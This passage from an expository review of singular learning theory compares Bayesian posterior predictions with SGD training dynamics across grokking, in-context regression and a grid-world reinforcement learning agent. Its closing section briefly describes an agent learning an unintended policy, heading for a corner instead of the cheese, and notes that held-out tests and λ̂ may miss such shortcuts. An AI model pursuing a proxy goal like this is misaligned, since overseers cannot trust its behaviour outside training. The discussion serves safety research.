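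This test was harder to pass than the one in the toy model, because the account also specifies when there should be no detour, and λ̂ could have crossed at the wrong M. But Carroll and colleagues inferred the Bayesian transition from λ̂ rather than observing it. They estimated λ̂ only for fully trained networks, and their value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very long lists, not from networks passing through ridge regression on the way to memorising. They also assumed that the constant terms cancel. Above M = 32, λ̂ for memorising stopped rising, which they think may mean that these networks had not fully learned the memorising strategy.

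Another, simpler explanation for the detour could be that the network learns to use the context faster than it memorises, as in a model of a related classification task that Carroll and colleagues cite. Longer lists presumably take longer to memorise, so this difference in speed would also make the detour grow with M.

With 362 or more rules, training does not match the Bayesian prediction. Memorising always has a slightly lower loss, so the posterior must favour it once n is large enough, yet these networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but do not settle the question. The toy model has a similar gap at the pentagon, but that one is known to occur because the sixth feature usually gets no gradient.

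### Grokking, where complexity falls

In the October 2023 exchange about phase transitions, Murfet cited a post by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob on the learning coefficient of modular addition. He regarded the post as evidence for a Bayesian transition in that setting. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports similar results, averaged over 100 random seeds, for two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units that learned addition modulo 53. As these networks grokked, their estimated learning coefficient λ̂, computed from the training data alone, climbed to a peak and then declined while accuracy on new examples rose. Training accuracy hardly changed during this decline.

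Complexity falls here while the training loss stays close to zero, so the opposing staircases of the toy model do not appear. The result fits a Bayesian preference for solutions with low λ, but it does not provide a Bayesian antecedent. When the losses are equal, the leading terms favour the solution with lower λ at every sample size, so a crossover could come only from the constant terms. Using the population loss makes the memorising solution do even worse. The paper infers from λ̂ which solution the posterior prefers, and states that it does not equate sample size with training time.

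The paper also derives formulas for λ, but they do not show that the generalising solution is simpler. With modulus p and K hidden units, they give at most pK/2 for a memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising one. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these come to 27,136 and 80,896. The generalising figure is larger, but it should be smaller if λ falls as the network generalises. The two figures are not comparable, however, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second.

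If we let both layers vary, the network has 162,816 parameters, so no solution can have a λ above 81,408. A fall to 80,896 would then be less than 1%. The paper allows that the trained network may use fewer distinct hidden units than it has, in which case the fall can be larger. In its experiments, the final λ̂ grew linearly with p and K. The claim that the generalising solution is simpler therefore depends on the measured fall in λ̂.

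### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training reinforces those that earn reward. The agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main setting, 40% of episodes place the cheese in the top-left corner, and the rest place it at random. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so one can calculate exactly the agent's regret, which is the gap between its average return and the best possible one. Regret takes the place of the loss.

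The agent's behaviour also falls into three recognisable phases. At first it moves up or left with equal probability. Later it takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it can, and finally it goes straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, λ̂ averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these phases, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. This is the closest match to the toy model's staircases. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the largest share of runs with two transitions, so the 25 runs do not show how common the pattern is. λ̂ also declined gradually during the last phase of every run, although the behaviour hardly changed.

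The paper proves a version of the free energy formula for a posterior over policies (rules for choosing actions) that weights each policy by exp(−n × estimated regret). The theorem requires that no episode can do better than the best average return from its starting position, which is true of the grid because moves have no random outcomes. The paper infers the posterior's behavior from λ̂. Regrets in this task differ by less than 1, so the average values of λ̂ would put the two crossovers at no fewer than about 630 and 1,480 episodes, ignoring constant terms. Sampling from the posterior could test these figures.

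When rewards lost value more slowly, the agent took longer to adopt the shortest path to the corner, and in some settings it skipped that phase. Slower loss of value reduces the difference in regret between wandering and direct routes. That would delay a Bayesian crossover, but it also weakens the gradient that SGD follows, so the result does not favour either explanation.

### Murfet's 2023 statement and the position in 2026

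Murfet wrote in 2023 that Bayesian transitions had not yet been established in non-toy networks, though he thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist. He expected a proof to be hard and suggested comparing estimates of λ instead. The later evidence is indirect in this way, so his statement still holds.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, treats the link between the posterior and gradient descent as a central open question. One of its problems, "Opposing staircases", starts with deep linear networks, whose training has an exact solution. In these networks, each plateau is at a saddle, where the volume definition of λ does not apply. Levine asks for a replacement for λ and for a proof or disproof that the replacement rises as the loss falls. One candidate in the survey measures the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is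 within ε of the saddle's, above or below.

A small case suggests that this candidate will fail. The earlier network that learns multiplication by s with two weights, a and b, has the loss (s − ab)²/2. Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from the saddle's by about s|ab|. The area where this difference is less than ε shrinks like ε log(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At a minimum, where ab = s, the loss is below ε on a strip whose width shrinks like √ε, so the exponent is 1/2. The candidate therefore decreases from the saddle to the minimum, when it should increase.

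In a two-layer linear network with more directions to learn, the exponent is 1 at every saddle on the staircase, because the loss equals the saddle's value along a whole surface through the saddle, and the volume close to that surface shrinks in proportion to ε. The candidate therefore has the same value at every saddle. A better candidate might solve the problem for deep linear networks, but the Bayesian and dynamical accounts already predict the same order of events in those networks.

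### Does the posterior describe SGD at all?

Sceptics have a strong case. SGD never computes a posterior, and the dataset can stay the same while a network goes through all its stages. Any large change in a network's structure is likely to change λ̂, so a match between stages and changes in λ̂ does not show that complexity influences training. Proponents also accept changes in either direction, explaining a rise in λ̂ as necessary for accuracy and a fall as simplification. Unless they specify in advance which will occur, they are not making a real prediction. In the clearest cases where SGD and the posterior should differ, at the pentagon and with 362 or more rules, SGD has not reached the solutions where the posterior would concentrate.

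Proponents reply that they do not equate the two. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* treats Bayesian inference as an idealised process that suggests predictions, which experiments then test. Carroll and colleagues propose that training follows a separate principle in which loss and λ are both central, but say that its precise form is still unknown. Theory also provides partial links. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* cites work by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei to argue that SGD with a constant step size often behaves like Langevin dynamics, a random walk whose long-run distribution is a posterior. Levine cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

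The comparison between SGD and Langevin dynamics fails where the toy model departs from the posterior. Langevin dynamics adds noise to every parameter, so a switched-off feature would eventually drift back into use. The noise in SGD comes from differences between batches, so a parameter whose gradient is zero on every batch gets no noise. The sceptics are therefore right that the posterior cannot substitute for SGD in general. Their objections are weaker against the more modest claim that loss and λ together help predict the course of training. The best support for that claim is the regression experiment with lists of rules, where the difference in λ̂ matched whether the detour was present.

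### Why safety researchers care

Two networks can perform equally well on data like their training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Levine notes that ordinary held-out tests cannot distinguish such networks, so safety researchers want to know which solution training selects. For example, partway through training, the grid agent reaches the cheese whenever the cheese is in the top-left corner, but it heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

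*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* argues that such behaviour need not be just a failure of optimisation. According to the free energy formula, the posterior can favour a policy whose regret is higher than another's by δ if its λ is lower by more than δn/log n. For δ = 0.001 and a million episodes, a difference of 73 in λ is enough, and the grid agent's phases differ by more than that in average λ̂. If SGD behaves similarly, a simple unintended policy could persist until training has used much more data.

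The toy model does not show that λ̂ would warn of a harmful change. Its measurements are too coarse to tell whether λ̂ changes before the loss does. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to appear clearly in the λ̂ of a whole network. Going from the pentagon to the hexagon raises λ by 1.5, but repeated estimates for the 50,000-parameter regression model had a standard deviation of 4.2. A single estimate could easily miss a change as small as one new feature, and a small change can still be harmful. A low λ does not guarantee safety either. Levine points out that the theory does not imply that the selected solution is the intended one rather than a shortcut that worked during training.
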